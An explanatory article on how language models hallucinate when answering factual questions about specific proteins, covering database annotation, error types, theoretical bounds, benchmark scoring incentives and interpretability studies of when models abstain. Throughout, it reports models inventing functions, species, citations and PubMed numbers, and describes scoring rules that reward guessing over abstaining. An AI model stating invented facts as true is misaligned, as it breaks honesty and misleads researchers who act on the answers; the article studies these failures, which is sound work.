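# Hallucination in language models answering factual questions about specific proteins

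## What a question about a protein asks, and what counts as a wrong answer

A language model is a program that writes text by continuing the text it receives. People ask these programs factual questions about proteins, such as what a protein does, where in the cell it sits, and which family it belongs to. Some of the replies are hallucinations, which here means fluent answers, stated as fact, that are false or that no evidence supports. Instead of guessing, a model can abstain by replying that it has no answer or that nobody has established one. Protein designers use "hallucination" in an unrelated sense, to mean deliberately generating new proteins with a neural network.

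To judge an answer, a reader has to check it against a reference, usually an entry in a protein database. This requires a little biology and some knowledge of what the databases contain, because most proteins' entries include very little that anyone has tested in a laboratory.

### Proteins and the three usual questions

A gene is a stretch of DNA, and many genes carry the instructions for making a protein. A protein is a chain of amino acids, of which there are twenty standard kinds. Biologists write the chain as a string of letters, one per amino acid, called the protein's sequence. The chain folds into a shape that determines what the protein can bind and which chemical reactions it can speed up. The average protein in the curated part of the main public database has 363 amino acids, and the longest, mouse titin, has 35,213, according to Expasy's *UniProtKB/Swiss-Prot protein knowledgebase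 release 2026_04 statistics* (2026).

People ask about a protein's function more than any other fact about it. Tartrate-resistant acid phosphatase type 5, for example, is an enzyme, a protein that speeds up a chemical reaction. It removes phosphate groups from other molecules in acidic surroundings, and it also takes part in breaking down bone. Either the chemistry or the larger process answers the question "what does it do?", and it is unclear from such a short question which one the asker wants.

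Subcellular location is the place in or around the cell where the protein works. The protein ZO-1 sits at tight junctions, the seals between neighbouring cells in a sheet of tissue. Many proteins occupy more than one place, so an answer that names only one can be true but incomplete.

A protein family is a group of proteins that share an ancestor and, usually, a recognisable stretch of sequence. Knowing a protein's family narrows down its function but doesn't fully determine it. For example, subtilisin-like protease 1 belongs to peptidase family S8, whose members generally cut other proteins, but family membership doesn't show which proteins it cuts.

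### Names and relatives

Different laboratories often discovered and named the same protein independently. The phosphatase above also goes by TRAP, TRACP and its gene symbol, ACP5. The abbreviation TRAP also stands for a surface protein of the malaria parasite and for a bacterial protein that binds RNA. Biologists call the rat and human phosphatases by the same name, but their database entries have different stable identifiers, called accessions (P29288 for the rat protein and P13686 for the human one).

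A name-based question identifies the protein by name, gene symbol or identifier, and it has all of this ambiguity unless the asker adds the species or the accession. A sequence-based question gives only the string of amino acids. This makes it clear which chain the asker means, but the question contains no words that might link the chain to the literature.

Homologs, which are proteins related by common ancestry, are another source of wrong answers. An ortholog is a protein's counterpart in another species, and a paralog is a relative that arose when a gene was duplicated. GMP reductase and IMP dehydrogenase, for example, are homologs that share a barrel-shaped fold. Both act on purine nucleotides, small molecules of a kind that cells use to build RNA. GMP reductase converts GMP into IMP, while IMP dehydrogenase catalyzes a step in converting IMP into GMP. The two enzymes have similar sequences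 and act on some of the same molecules, but it would be wrong to attribute one enzyme's reaction to the other.

Biologists routinely have to infer facts about one protein from its homologs. The inference is reliable when the sequences are very similar. Liu, Shen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Generative reasoning emulating expert curation moves protein functional annotation beyond pattern matching* that it becomes much less reliable once fewer than about 25 to 30 per cent of the amino acids match. It can also fail when two proteins have the same fold but different functions.

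### What the databases record

The main public protein database is UniProt. It has a reviewed section, Swiss-Prot, where expert curators read papers, weigh computational predictions and write the entries, and an unreviewed section, TrEMBL, which is annotated by software. Expasy counted 576,073 Swiss-Prot entries in November 2026, while UniProt (2026) had 202,556,314 TrEMBL entries in its January release. Curators have reviewed roughly one entry in 350.

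More than 95 per cent of the proteins in UniProt come from translated gene sequences, according to *Developing SCL2205*, a paper on a dataset of protein locations. Someone sequenced a genome and software found the genes, but nobody necessarily studied the proteins themselves. Bateman, Martin and colleagues (2024), in *UniProt*, describe how automatic rules sort sequences into families by their domain signatures (sequence patterns that mark a family or a functional part), then transfer names, reactions, locations and other facts from studied members to unstudied ones. They also report that a language model called ProtNLM has named more than 28 million proteins previously labelled "uncharacterized". A name in TrEMBL can therefore be a model's output too, which matters to anyone who uses it to check another model.

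An entry holds free text alongside several kinds of standard label:

- A Gene Ontology (GO) term comes from a controlled vocabulary for molecular function, biological process and cellular location. The phosphatase has GO:0003993, "acid phosphatase activity".
- An EC number classifies the reaction an enzyme catalyses, in four steps from general to specific. Acid phosphatase is 3.1.3.2: the 3 stands for enzymes that split bonds with water, 3.1 for those that split ester bonds, 3.1.3 for those that free a phosphate group, and the last digit for this particular enzyme.
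- An evidence code shows what a statement rests on. In the tag ECO:0000269|PubMed:12214233 the first half means that a curator relied on an experiment, and the second half is the number of the paper in PubMed, the index of biomedical literature. Other codes mark statements inferred from a similar protein or produced by an automatic rule.

The evidence code lets a reader trace a statement back to a publication, a transfer rule or an algorithm, as *Exploring protein glycosylation across GlyGen, UniProtKB, and related knowledgebases for data integration* explains. This matters when researchers score a model's answers against a reference annotation, the database statement they treat as correct, because an annotation inferred from a related protein is itself a prediction.

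UniProt also grades the evidence that each protein exists. Expasy lists 21.2 per cent of Swiss-Prot entries with evidence at protein level and 66.9 per cent as inferred from homology. These grades are easy to misread because they don't cover what is known about a protein's function. A protein can have the top grade because instruments detected it in a sample, even if its function is completely unknown.

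Even in Swiss-Prot, the curated section, many entries have blanks. About 83 per cent have a comment on function, 90 per cent on family or similarity, and only 63 per cent on location.

### How a model produces an answer

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. To answer a question, it computes a probability for every possible next token, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats until the answer is complete. Cossio (2025), in *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models*, notes that factual accuracy is not the direct goal of this procedure. The answer is accurate to the extent that the probable continuation is also true.

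A closed-book answer rests only on what the model learned in training, without looking anything up in a database such as UniProt. Grounding means giving the model database records, tool outputs or papers on which it must base its answer. A grounded answer can also be wrong in a second way, by contradicting that material. Cossio distinguishes factuality errors, which conflict with facts about the world, from faithfulness errors, which conflict with the input. For example, an answer that accurately repeats an outdated database entry can be faithful but false.

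### The kinds of error

Liu and colleagues put 300 questions to twelve language models. Each question consisted of an amino-acid sequence and a request for information such as the protein's main function, family or pathway. Human experts scored every answer against a prepared key: +1 for correct, 0 for partly correct, and −1 for an answer with factual errors. The same answers were also scored, without the key, by SeqStudio, the group's own annotation system, which feeds the outputs of sequence-analysis tools to a language model.

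In a plain case of wrong identity, one model called GMP reductase a glutamate dehydrogenase. GMP reductase belongs to purine salvage, the recycling of used nucleotides, whereas glutamate dehydrogenase turns glutamate into α-ketoglutarate as part of amino-acid metabolism. The model got the name, reaction and pathway wrong, but they were consistent with each other because glutamate dehydrogenase does catalyse that reaction in that pathway. A reader who checked the answer only for internal consistency would find no error. Pavlyshenko and Pavlyshenko (2026), in *QLoRA Fine-Tuning of Ministral LLM for Sequence-to-Function Protein Annotation*, found the same pattern in a small model that they had trained to write database-style descriptions. Its description of one phosphatase was well written and in the style of a database curator, but wrongly called the protein a calcium sensor.

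Sometimes a model gets a protein's biological setting right but its mechanism wrong. LP9B is a lytic polysaccharide monooxygenase, an enzyme that uses copper to cut cellulose by oxidation. The model called it a pectate lyase, which cuts a different material, pectin, by β-elimination. Both enzymes attack plant cell walls, so someone who knew only that LP9B had to do with cell walls would probably accept the answer. Liu and colleagues classify this as an error of mechanism, though their experts also marked the protein type and the substrate as wrong, and the case could just as well count as mistaken identity. A laboratory that trusted the answer would test the enzyme on pectin and might well conclude that its sample was inactive.

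An invented detail is harder to catch when the core of the answer is true. In one answer that Pavlyshenko and Pavlyshenko examined, the model correctly gave the core function of a subunit of Complex I, part of the machinery that cells use to extract energy from food. It then added that the subunit is essential for assembling the complex, which the curated entry does not support. They consider this the most dangerous failure in practice. The correct part of the answer makes readers more likely to believe the rest.

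An answer can also be wrong because it gives a fact that is true of a different protein. The same model reproduced the function of a pig skin protein word for word but attributed the protein to humans. This mistake may be harmless if the protein has changed little between mammals, but it does harm when the fact differs between species, as tissue distribution and drug effects often do. A model can make the same mistake within one species by confusing paralogs, whose names may differ by a single digit.

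Invented identifiers and citations are a separate problem, because they can accompany a correct answer. Pavlyshenko and Pavlyshenko trained their model on entries that included evidence tags, and it learned to write tags in the right form but with the wrong numbers, because a PubMed number is an arbitrary integer that a model cannot derive from a sequence. These numbers run into the tens of millions with few gaps, so an invented one will usually lead to a real paper on another subject, and someone has to read the title to catch the error.

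Last, a model may give a definite answer where nothing is known. For a protein that UniProt lists as uncharacterized, the correct reply is to abstain or to give an inference labelled as one. "It has a kinase domain, so it probably transfers phosphate groups" is reasonable for an unstudied protein if the domain is there. "It phosphorylates the insulin receptor in liver cells" is a hallucination unless someone has done the experiment. Pavlyshenko and Pavlyshenko quote a fallback sentence from their model that falls between the two, "May be involved in the regulation of cell proliferation". This is a claim, not an abstention, but it is so vague that hardly any experiment could refute it.

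### When a generic answer counts as wrong

The experts and SeqStudio disagreed about the model's answer on GPX4. This enzyme is a glutathione peroxidase, which uses the small molecule glutathione to neutralise peroxides. Unlike its paralogs, it repairs peroxidised phospholipids, the damaged fats of cell membranes, and so suppresses ferroptosis, an iron-dependent form of cell death. The model described a generic glutathione peroxidase, an antioxidant that reduces hydrogen peroxide. The experts scored the answer −1 because it missed the connection with ferroptosis. SeqStudio scored it +1 because the family and the core reaction were right.

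Liu and colleagues attribute the split between the judges to a difference in evaluation philosophy, but their scale suggests a simpler explanation. A score of 0 is for answers that have no clear factual error but lack key details, and the scale's example is an answer that gives the right broad enzyme class without substrate specificity. The GPX4 answer nearly fits that description, yet neither judge gave it a 0. The −1 would be fair if hydrogen peroxide were the wrong substrate, but GPX4 does reduce hydrogen peroxide, even though that isn't what makes the enzyme interesting.

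Under the definition of hallucination used here, the answer is incomplete but not hallucinated, though this depends on the question. "Glutathione peroxidase" is a complete answer when the question is which family the protein belongs to. The same description is useless when the question is what sets GPX4 apart from the other glutathione peroxidases, and it becomes false if the model presents it as the distinguishing feature. Scorers should decide how much detail a correct answer needs before they read any answers.

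### Why "absent from the database" does not mean "false"

For years biologists knew human BLVRB (P30043) as an enzyme that helps break down heme, the iron-bearing part of haemoglobin, in the fetal liver. A later paper showed that it also attaches nitric oxide groups to particular proteins, including the insulin receptor, and so inhibits insulin signalling. Bateman and colleagues describe how UniProt's curators read the paper and added the new function to the protein's entry. If a model had repeated the paper's claim before then, its answer would have been true and supported by an experiment, but missing from the UniProt entry.

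A blank in a database entry mostly reflects how far curators have got. Over a third of Swiss-Prot entries have no comment on location, although all of those proteins are located somewhere in or around the cell. Curators can record an explicit negative in GO with the qualifier NOT, but they rarely do, and without it a protein may or may not have a function that isn't listed.

Whole entries can also be missing. UniProt (2025) announced that from the first release of 2026 it would restrict unreviewed entries largely to reference proteomes, the protein sets of selected representative genomes, with exceptions for proteins that have experimental GO annotations or other important data such as a 3D structure. *UniProt data pruning and the growing invisibility of the dark proteome* describes how removed sequences stay in an archive called UniParc, which keeps links to source records that may no longer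 appear in the main database. An accession with no current entry may therefore have been retired rather than invented, and searching UniParc can help to tell which.

Researchers differ in how they score claims that go beyond the reference annotation. Liu and colleagues compared SeqStudio's output with Swiss-Prot. When SeqStudio gave a confident answer in a field that the Swiss-Prot entry left blank, they called the answer an "extension" and did not score it. Pavlyshenko and Pavlyshenko told their automatic grader to penalise unsupported additions. A score that leaves such claims out doesn't measure accuracy in the blank fields, where a user most needs help. Penalising the claims marks down some true statements along with the invented ones.

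A person judging a single answer can usefully distinguish claims that the evidence contradicts, claims supported by evidence not yet in the database, and claims with no evidence anywhere. A claim missing from the database may still be supported by a paper on the right protein in the right species. If there is no such paper, and no sound inference from a related protein or a domain supports the claim, a model that states it as fact has hallucinated, even if an experiment confirms it five years later.

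## Why a model invents an answer instead of saying it does not know

In pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next token across a very large collection of text, which yields a base model. In post-training, developers adjust the base model to answer questions helpfully and to decline some that it can't answer. When asked about an obscure protein, a model may have learned neither the relevant fact in pretraining nor a reliable habit of declining in post-training. Researchers have proposed several reasons why it then writes a specific answer instead of abstaining. Their evidence ranges from mathematical proofs to a few suggestive cases, and very little of it comes from proteins.

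### Facts that appear only once

Nobody can work out a stranger's birthday from other people's birthdays, so a model whose training text didn't include the date has to guess. Kalai and Vempala (2023) proved in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* that a base model that predicts text well will get such arbitrary facts wrong at some minimum rate, even if its training text contains no errors.

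Their proof uses an old statistical estimate by Alan Turing. Suppose a birdwatcher logs 100 sightings, and 20 are of species seen only once. The chance that the next bird belongs to a species not yet logged is then about 20 per cent. Similarly, if a fifth of the statements of arbitrary facts in a training text appear only once, about a fifth of the arbitrary facts in further text of that kind will be new to the model.

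A base model imitates its training text, which mostly states facts outright. It therefore keeps making factual claims at about the same rate when it writes about people or proteins that the text didn't cover. It can't distinguish the true claims from the many false ones that look just like them, so most of what it writes there is false. Facts that appear only once in the training text are useful only for estimating how many facts the text left out, and they aren't necessarily the ones the model gets wrong.

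*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) extends the argument to questions and to replies such as "I don't know". The paper starts from the fact that any model can be used to classify statements, by accepting as true those to which it gives a probability above some threshold. If no pattern separates true statements from false ones, this classification will contain mistakes. The model's error rate when generating answers is then at least roughly twice its error rate when classifying statements.

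For arbitrary facts, they assume that each question has one right answer, drawn at random from a list of possible answers and independently of every other question. With probability of at least 99 per cent, the error rate then satisfies

error rate ≥ s − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here N is the number of examples in the training text, and s is the number of questions the text answers exactly once, divided by N. E is the smallest number of wrong answers available for any question. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration. It considers all the answers the model rates as more probable than 1/E, and is the gap between the total probability the model gives them and their share of the training text. Kalai and colleagues argue that δ is small after pretraining, because otherwise training could improve the model's predictions just by scaling those probabilities up or down.

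Take an invented example. A training text contains 10,000 statements about where particular proteins sit in the cell, and 2,000 of them are the only statement about their protein, so s is 0.2. Kalai and colleagues summarise the equivalent case for birthdays by writing that one expects base models to hallucinate on at least 20 per cent of such facts. The formula guarantees much less, as these three cases show (all with s = 0.2 and δ = 0):

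| Statements (N) | Possible answers | 2/E | (35 + 6 ln N)/√N | Guaranteed minimum error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 | 0.22 | 0.90 | none |
| 100 million | 10 | 0.22 | 0.015 | none |
| 100 million | 1,000 | 0.002 | 0.015 | 18 per cent |

With 10,000 statements and ten possible locations, the right-hand side is −0.92, which rules nothing out. More text would shrink the term that contains N, but the right-hand side would stay negative because, with only nine wrong locations, 2/E alone is larger than s.

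As a rough estimate, about 20 per cent of new location questions would concern proteins that the text never covered. A model guessing blindly among ten locations would get nine in ten of these wrong, or about 18 per cent of all the questions. Kalai and colleagues prove that a calibrated model can keep its error rate down to about this level, plus a margin that shrinks as the text grows. The 18 per cent is a reasonable estimate under their assumptions, but the theorem doesn't show that a model must make that many errors.

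Kalai and Vempala's earlier bound subtracts a smaller correction for the amount of text, 7/√N, which is 0.07 in the example. It also subtracts 300 times the ratio of true statements to possible false ones. If false statements outnumber true ones by a million to one, a perfectly calibrated model must still hallucinate at least about 13 per cent of the time. With ten possible locations per protein, the ratio is one to nine, so this bound falls below zero and doesn't give a minimum hallucination rate either.

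Some protein facts fit the assumptions better than others. A protein's family isn't arbitrary, because domain signatures reveal it, and related proteins often share a location in the cell. Kalai and Vempala found no statistical reason for a model to hallucinate on facts that follow rules or that appear more than once in the training text. Arbitrary identifiers, such as accession or PubMed numbers, probably fit the assumptions best, because there are so many wrong ones to choose from.

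Models became notorious for inventing article titles, which Kalai and Vempala note their theorem doesn't explain. The title of a published article usually appears in many places, such as indexes, CVs and other papers' reference lists, so there is no statistical reason for a model to invent one. Kalai and Vempala suggest that limited model capacity may be one reason, and the work on internal signals described below offers another.

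### The objection that a model could simply abstain

The main objection to the statistical argument, which Kalai and colleagues raise themselves, is that a model does not have to answer. A program with a fixed list of questions and answers and a calculator, which replies "I don't know" to everything else, would never hallucinate. It would also be badly miscalibrated in their sense, because it would say "I don't know" far more often than the phrase appears in ordinary text. They conclude that hallucination is inevitable only for base models, and post-training can change this.

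Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, show that giving up calibration isn't enough to prevent hallucination. They define innovation as the probability that a model gives to statements absent from its training data. Under Kalai and Vempala's basic assumptions, a calibrated model that is missing enough facts must innovate, and a model that innovates will, with high probability, hallucinate. A miscalibrated model avoids this only if it stops making new statements. Adding training data doesn't prevent hallucination either if the model still innovates.

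This reply depends on Das and Srivastava's assumption that every statement outside the training data is equally likely to be true. That assumption suits facts like birthdays better than it suits biology. A biologist who infers an enzyme's reaction from a close homolog is making a new statement that is much more likely to be true than a random one. A model that made only inferences of this kind would innovate constantly and could still be right most of the time. It needs some way to distinguish a sound inference from a blind guess, and to abstain when it can only guess.

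*Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes confident hallucination as a form of miscalibration, meaning that the model's confidence in an answer does not reflect how likely the answer is to be correct. Kalai and Vempala's title seems to contradict this because they use "calibrated" differently, for a model that gives statements about the same probability as the training text does.

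A base model can assign reasonable probabilities to the possible answers and still write one that expresses no doubt. For an unfamiliar protein, it might give each of ten locations a probability of 10 per cent, which fairly reflects its lack of information. It then picks one at random and writes "This protein sits in the mitochondrion." The person who asked sees only that sentence, not the probabilities.

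### Scores that reward guessing

Post-training could teach a model to abstain whenever it would otherwise guess. Kalai and colleagues argue that developers have a reason to stop short of this, because the tests they use to compare models reward guessing.

Suppose a test gives 1 point for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −c for a wrong answer. If the model's chance of being right is p, the expected score for answering is p − c(1 − p). Answering beats abstaining when this is above zero, which means

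p > c/(1 + c)

If a wrong answer costs nothing, the threshold is zero, and any guess with some chance of being right is worth making. With a penalty of 1 point the model should answer only if it is more than 50 per cent likely to be right. A penalty of 3 raises the threshold to 75 per cent, and a penalty of 9 raises it to 90 per cent. (Kalai and colleagues print a penalty of 2 for the 75 per cent threshold, but their own formula gives 3.)

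If a model blindly guesses a protein's location from ten options, its expected score is 0.1 when wrong answers score zero and −0.8 when each wrong answer loses a point. Compared with saying it does not know, guessing therefore raises the model's score under the first rule but lowers it under the second. Kalai and colleagues propose that test instructions state how confident a model should be before answering, so that it can adapt its behaviour.

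In a review of ten widely used benchmarks on subjects including general knowledge, mathematics and programming, nine marked answers right or wrong and gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, used a graded scale, but an abstention could still score lower than a fair answer containing a hallucination. Letting a model search the web doesn't change the incentive, because the benchmarks still reward guessing whenever the search finds nothing useful.

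The scale Liu and colleagues used is better in this respect because a wrong answer loses a point. But if an abstention scores 0, the same as a partly correct answer, the model loses nothing by giving a vague answer instead of abstaining.

The arithmetic is correct, and the survey shows that the incentive exists, but neither shows how much hallucination the incentive causes. Measuring that would require training the same model under different scoring rules. Training methods that reward abstention test the idea more directly. The rule also requires a model to have a usable estimate of p, so it matters whether anything inside the model distinguishes facts it has learned from facts it hasn't.

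### Internal signals for known and unknown names

A language model represents each token as a long list of numbers, which it updates layer by layer. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that breaks this list into a small number of components, called features, many of which correspond to a recognisable concept. Researchers can strengthen or weaken a feature while the model runs and see how the model's output changes.

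Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) used this method on the 2- and 9-billion-parameter versions of Google's Gemma 2 in *Do I Know This Entity?*, and repeated the work on Llama 3.1. They asked the models for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong. One feature was active for names such as LeBron James and the Beatles song "Yellow Submarine". Another was active for an invented player called Wilson Brown, for "Turquoise Submarine" and for the misspelling "Michael Joordan".

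They then asked the chat version of the smaller Gemma model 100 questions about unknown entities. Strengthening the unknown-entity feature made the model decline almost every question. Strengthening the known-entity feature reduced refusals slightly and led the model to invent an answer about Wilson Brown, whom it had otherwise declined to discuss. Removing the unknown-entity feature from the model's weights reduced refusals a lot. The effects were weaker in the larger Gemma model and in Llama.

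The unknown-entity feature also interfered with recall. Some later parts of the model retrieve facts by attending to the name in the question, and they attended to it less when the feature was strong. The feature therefore seems to affect both whether the model answers and what information it can use when it does.

In March 2025, Anthropic researchers writing in the Transformer Circuits Thread traced a similar mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku. They found that any question from a user switches on a group of "can't answer" features by default, and that features for known entities and known answers suppress this group. The model answered "Basketball" when asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, but apologised and declined to answer when asked the same about Michael Batkin, an unfamiliar name.

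When the researchers strengthened the known-answer features in the Batkin question, the model named an apparently random sport, in some cases chess. Weakening those features in the Jordan question sometimes produced words of doubt such as "Hypothetical". Switching on the unknown-name features did not make the model decline the Jordan question, and the researchers generally had to change features by much more than their natural activity. They concluded that they had found only part of the mechanism.

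The researchers' most useful example for protein questions is an error the model made without any intervention. When asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known deep-learning researcher, the model named a famous paper in the field that he didn't write. It declined to answer the same question about a less famous researcher. Several known-entity features were weakly active for Karpathy's name, and when the researchers suppressed them strongly enough, the model declined the Karpathy question too. Familiarity with the name seems to have been enough to switch off the refusal, even though the model lacked the requested fact.

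A gene symbol could have the same effect. MAPK15, for example, is a much less studied relative of the enzymes MAPK1 and MAPK3, which appear in many papers. If someone asks which proteins MAPK15 acts on, the familiar "MAPK" might activate known-entity features, which would suppress the "can't answer" features. The model would then name a plausible target, perhaps one of MAPK1's. The same could happen if someone asked about an obscure detail of a famous protein.

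This is an inference, because neither group tested gene or protein names. Researchers could check it by measuring these features for well-studied, obscure and invented gene symbols, then weakening the known-entity features to see whether the model starts to say it does not know.

Familiarity would be an imperfect guide even if the mechanism worked as intended. *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* (2026), which studied a Polish model, reports that steering suppressed abstention as easily as it induced it. It also warns that a system that abstains whenever a name is unfamiliar will do so more often for rarely mentioned entities. Such a system would tend to decline questions about little-studied proteins, including some it could have answered from a recognisable family name.

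### Signals that fail to stop an answer

Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, found that a model can contain information that a question is unanswerable and still answer it. They tested ten models, with 3 to 14 billion parameters, on questions with no definite answer, reading passages that lacked the answer, and multi-step questions with a necessary document removed. Just before each reply, they compared the model's score for the most likely first word of an answer with its score for the most likely first word of an abstention.

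The higher of these two scores predicted what the model did next in 97.6 per cent of cases. For unanswerable questions, the score for answering was higher 27 per cent of the time on average, with a range from 11 to 41 per cent across models. The gap between the scores still helped distinguish answerable questions from unanswerable ones. When one question of each kind was chosen at random, the gap favoured answering more strongly for the answerable question about 81 per cent of the time.

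Nguyen and colleagues traced the decision whether to answer or abstain to a small set of components, typically about 5 per cent of those in the model. Components that favour answering act in earlier layers, and those that favour abstaining act later, often too weakly to reverse the decision. Making the answering components ten times stronger almost eliminated abstentions on answerable questions, but making the abstaining components even a thousand times stronger hardly reduced the number of answers to unanswerable ones. They therefore describe hallucination as a failure of control rather than of knowledge.

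That label fits their test questions better than it fits rare facts, where the model both lacks the knowledge and fails to abstain. Their account also differs from Anthropic's, in which the model declines by default and a familiar name overrides this. Both accounts may be right, since the two groups studied different models and different kinds of question. A question about what an uncharacterized protein does resembles those Nguyen and colleagues used, because nobody has the answer. A question about a studied protein that the model has not learned about is closer to the Batkin case.

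Whether a model invents an answer also depends on the kind of fact requested. *Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested four models on questions about invented entities, with 200 questions for each of 15 kinds of fact, such as the country of a landmark or the chief executive of a company. Any specific answer counted as a hallucination, as when one model placed the non-existent "Tedoso Hall" in the United States.

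Lu and colleagues measured, for each kind of question, how well a single linear formula converts a model's internal representation of the subject into its representation of the answer. The models invented answers more often where the formula worked well, as with landmarks and countries, and the correlation ranged from 0.58 to 0.84 across the four models. They propose that the formula gives a model an easy way to produce an answer of the right type, even for an unfamiliar subject. On questions about real entities, the answers the models gave were also more accurate where the formula worked well.

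If this carries over to proteins, models may be especially likely to invent answers to questions about a protein's location, because "nucleus" or "cytoplasm" is always plausible. Lu and colleagues didn't test biological questions, and they couldn't fully rule out the simpler possibility that their measure reflects some questions having a few very common answers.

*SciHorizon-GENE* (2026) includes multiple-choice questions about gene synonyms and chromosome locations for which the correct option is "no right answer". Larger and newer models chose that option more reliably, but their success differed systematically between the two kinds of question. A model's ability to recognize that no answer exists thus seems to depend on the type of question as well as the model's capability.

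A model can easily produce the kind of detail an answer might contain without having any basis for it. In *Gene Set Summarization using Large Language Models* (2023), researchers asked a model to summarise what groups of genes have in common. Some summaries included plausible but invented p-values, which measure statistical significance, although the model had done no statistical test and nobody had asked for one.

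### Clues in the name and details from a relative

Gene and protein names are often descriptive, so a model can base a guess on them, but the names can be misleading. MLKL stands for "mixed lineage kinase domain-like", but the protein has the shape of a kinase without the activity. It kills cells by damaging their outer membrane. Biologists have studied MLKL closely, so a model may well have been trained on a correct description of it. For an obscure protein with a similar name, the model may have little information beyond the name.

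*GenoMorph* (2026) tested models on questions about genetic disease with and without the names of genes and related molecules. Without the names, a text-only Qwen3 model lost 39.66 percentage points of accuracy, which implies a fall from about 89 to 49 per cent. This shows that the model relies heavily on what it associates with names. The names mostly helped in this test, so the result doesn't show that they mislead the model.

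*AI Mindmeld* (2026) comes closer to showing harm. In its experiments, language models received a protein without its name, as an embedding, which is a list of numbers computed by another network. The models regularly reasoned as if the user had supplied a name, such as "Parvalbumin beta". All three models predicted protein properties less well after reasoning than when they answered directly. One interpretation in the paper is that a model settles on a familiar name and doesn't use other useful information in the embedding.

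Invented names offer a cleaner test because no true answer exists. The strongest figures come from programming, where *Refusing the Impossible* (2026) asked 17 models to write code with software packages that don't exist. For invented packages in npm, a large public collection of JavaScript code, the models complied 94 per cent of the time. They were about seven times more likely to accept a well-formed fictional package name than a misspelling of a real one. An invented gene symbol in the usual style might likewise be more likely to draw a false answer than a misspelled real one, though writing code is very different from answering questions about proteins.

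*Comparative assessment of large language models for microbial phenotype assignment* (Münch, Safaei and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest biological test, which used bacterial species rather than proteins. The researchers made up 200 species names and asked 57 models how much they knew about each. Half of the names combined an invented word with a real one, such as "Mycobacterium ferrum", whose genus is real. The researchers told the models to reply "NA" if a species wasn't real, yet 33.6 per cent of all replies claimed some knowledge.

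The rate ranged from 0.5 per cent for GPT-5 nano to 92 per cent for a small Llama model. GPT-5 claimed to know only 2.5 per cent of the names. Capable models can therefore largely avoid this error when the instructions invite them to say they do not know, but ordinary questions about proteins do not include such instructions.

Münch and colleagues also found that, among real species, models' assessments of their own knowledge differed most for some whose names had unusual spellings, had changed recently, or contained elements such as "pseudo-" that suggest false connections. One error resembles attributing the properties of a protein's relatives to the protein itself. Claude 3.5 Sonnet assigned *Brucella cytisi* to biosafety level 3, the category for dangerous pathogens, when it belongs in level 1. Taxonomists had only recently moved the species into *Brucella*, a genus with several serious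 pathogens, and the model probably classified it as dangerous because of its genus.

The most direct evidence about proteins comes from *FuncFetch*, a workflow that used GPT-4 to extract enzyme activities from papers on plants. The model sometimes listed human, mouse or rat enzymes and their substrates, although the paper never mentioned those species. This affected 3 to 7 per cent of entries for peroxidases, cytochrome P450s and oxygenases, which are found across all kinds of life, but only 0 to 1 per cent for families concentrated in plants.

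Medical researchers have written extensively about the human and rodent members of the widespread families, so we would expect this pattern if the model takes its details from well-studied relatives. The invented entries were also highly repetitive, so the study's researchers suspected that the model was reproducing training material. But they didn't set out to test this explanation, and the families differ in other ways too.

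Models may be biased toward famous genes in general. *Assessing the utility of large language models for phenotype-driven gene prioritization* had models suggest which gene might explain a patient's symptoms and found that they favoured highly cited genes such as BRCA1 and TP53.

A model can give a protein a wrong function that neither its name nor a related protein suggests. *Evaluation of large language models for discovery of gene set function* (2023) reports that four scientists checked 403 sentences GPT-4 had written about groups of genes and found that 15 gave a gene the wrong function. One sentence linked WDTC1 to the cell cycle and programmed cell death, but the gene actually helps tag proteins with ubiquitin, a small marker protein, and plays a role in forming fat tissue. The symbol WDTC1 refers to two types of repeated segment in the protein and doesn't suggest either of the functions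 GPT-4 gave. GPT-4 may have fallen back on functions that papers mention for many genes.

Names also have much less influence when the prompt gives the model better information. *Gene Set Summarization using Large Language Models* replaced the gene descriptions in a prompt with descriptions of unrelated genes but kept the symbols. Genes for breaking down sugar, for instance, got the descriptions of genes for taking material into the cell. The model summarised the descriptions and ignored the symbols. In *FuncFetch*, however, GPT-4 had the whole paper and still added enzymes from other species. The swapped descriptions were short and directly answered the question, whereas a research paper is long, discusses many enzymes and often leaves out details that the model has to enter in a table.

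## Testing what a model recalls about a named gene or protein

When a prompt contains only a protein's name, a closed-book model has to answer from what it learned in training. To measure how well it does this, testers usually take many entries from a database, turn one field of each into a question with fixed wording, and use the field's contents as the answer key. For example, the record that places the gene ACP5 on chromosome 19 yields the question "Which chromosome is ACP5 on?"

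Most large tests of this kind cover genes rather than proteins. For many questions this makes little difference, because a protein usually shares its symbol with the gene that encodes it. But a model can give the right chromosome for a gene and still fail to say what the protein does, so it matters which facts a test includes.

### GeneTuring

In *Benchmarking large language models for genomic knowledge with GeneTuring*, Shang, Liao and colleagues (2025) wrote 100 questions for each of 16 tasks. They collected three answers to each of the 1,600 questions from each of ten models and set-ups, and scored all 48,000 answers by hand.

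Some of the 16 tasks concern names, such as finding a gene's official symbol from an alias. Others cover which chromosome a gene is on, whether it codes for a protein, which genes play a part in a disease, or whether one protein switches a particular gene on or off. Six involve raw DNA sequences or code to analyse them. None is simply a question about what a protein does or where in the cell it is found.

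The scorers judged four things about each answer:

- whether the model understood the question
- whether it hallucinated, meaning that it understood the question but gave an answer worth zero
- whether it admitted that it could not answer
- whether the answer was correct, wholly or in part.

GeneTuring scores a partly correct answer as correct even if the model invented the rest. Its hallucination rate therefore includes only answers that are entirely wrong.

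The best-known result is for converting identifiers from Ensembl, a genome database, into gene symbols. For example, ENSG00000141510 is TP53. GPT-4o got 99 per cent of these wrong without web access, while the browser version of ChatGPT, which could search, got 99 per cent right. The statistical argument predicts the most errors on arbitrary facts like these, although anyone can look them up in seconds.

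Web access reduced errors on aliases and chromosome locations too. It made little difference on two tasks about SNPs, which are single positions where people's DNA differs. Shang and colleagues think this is because few web pages mention any given SNP.

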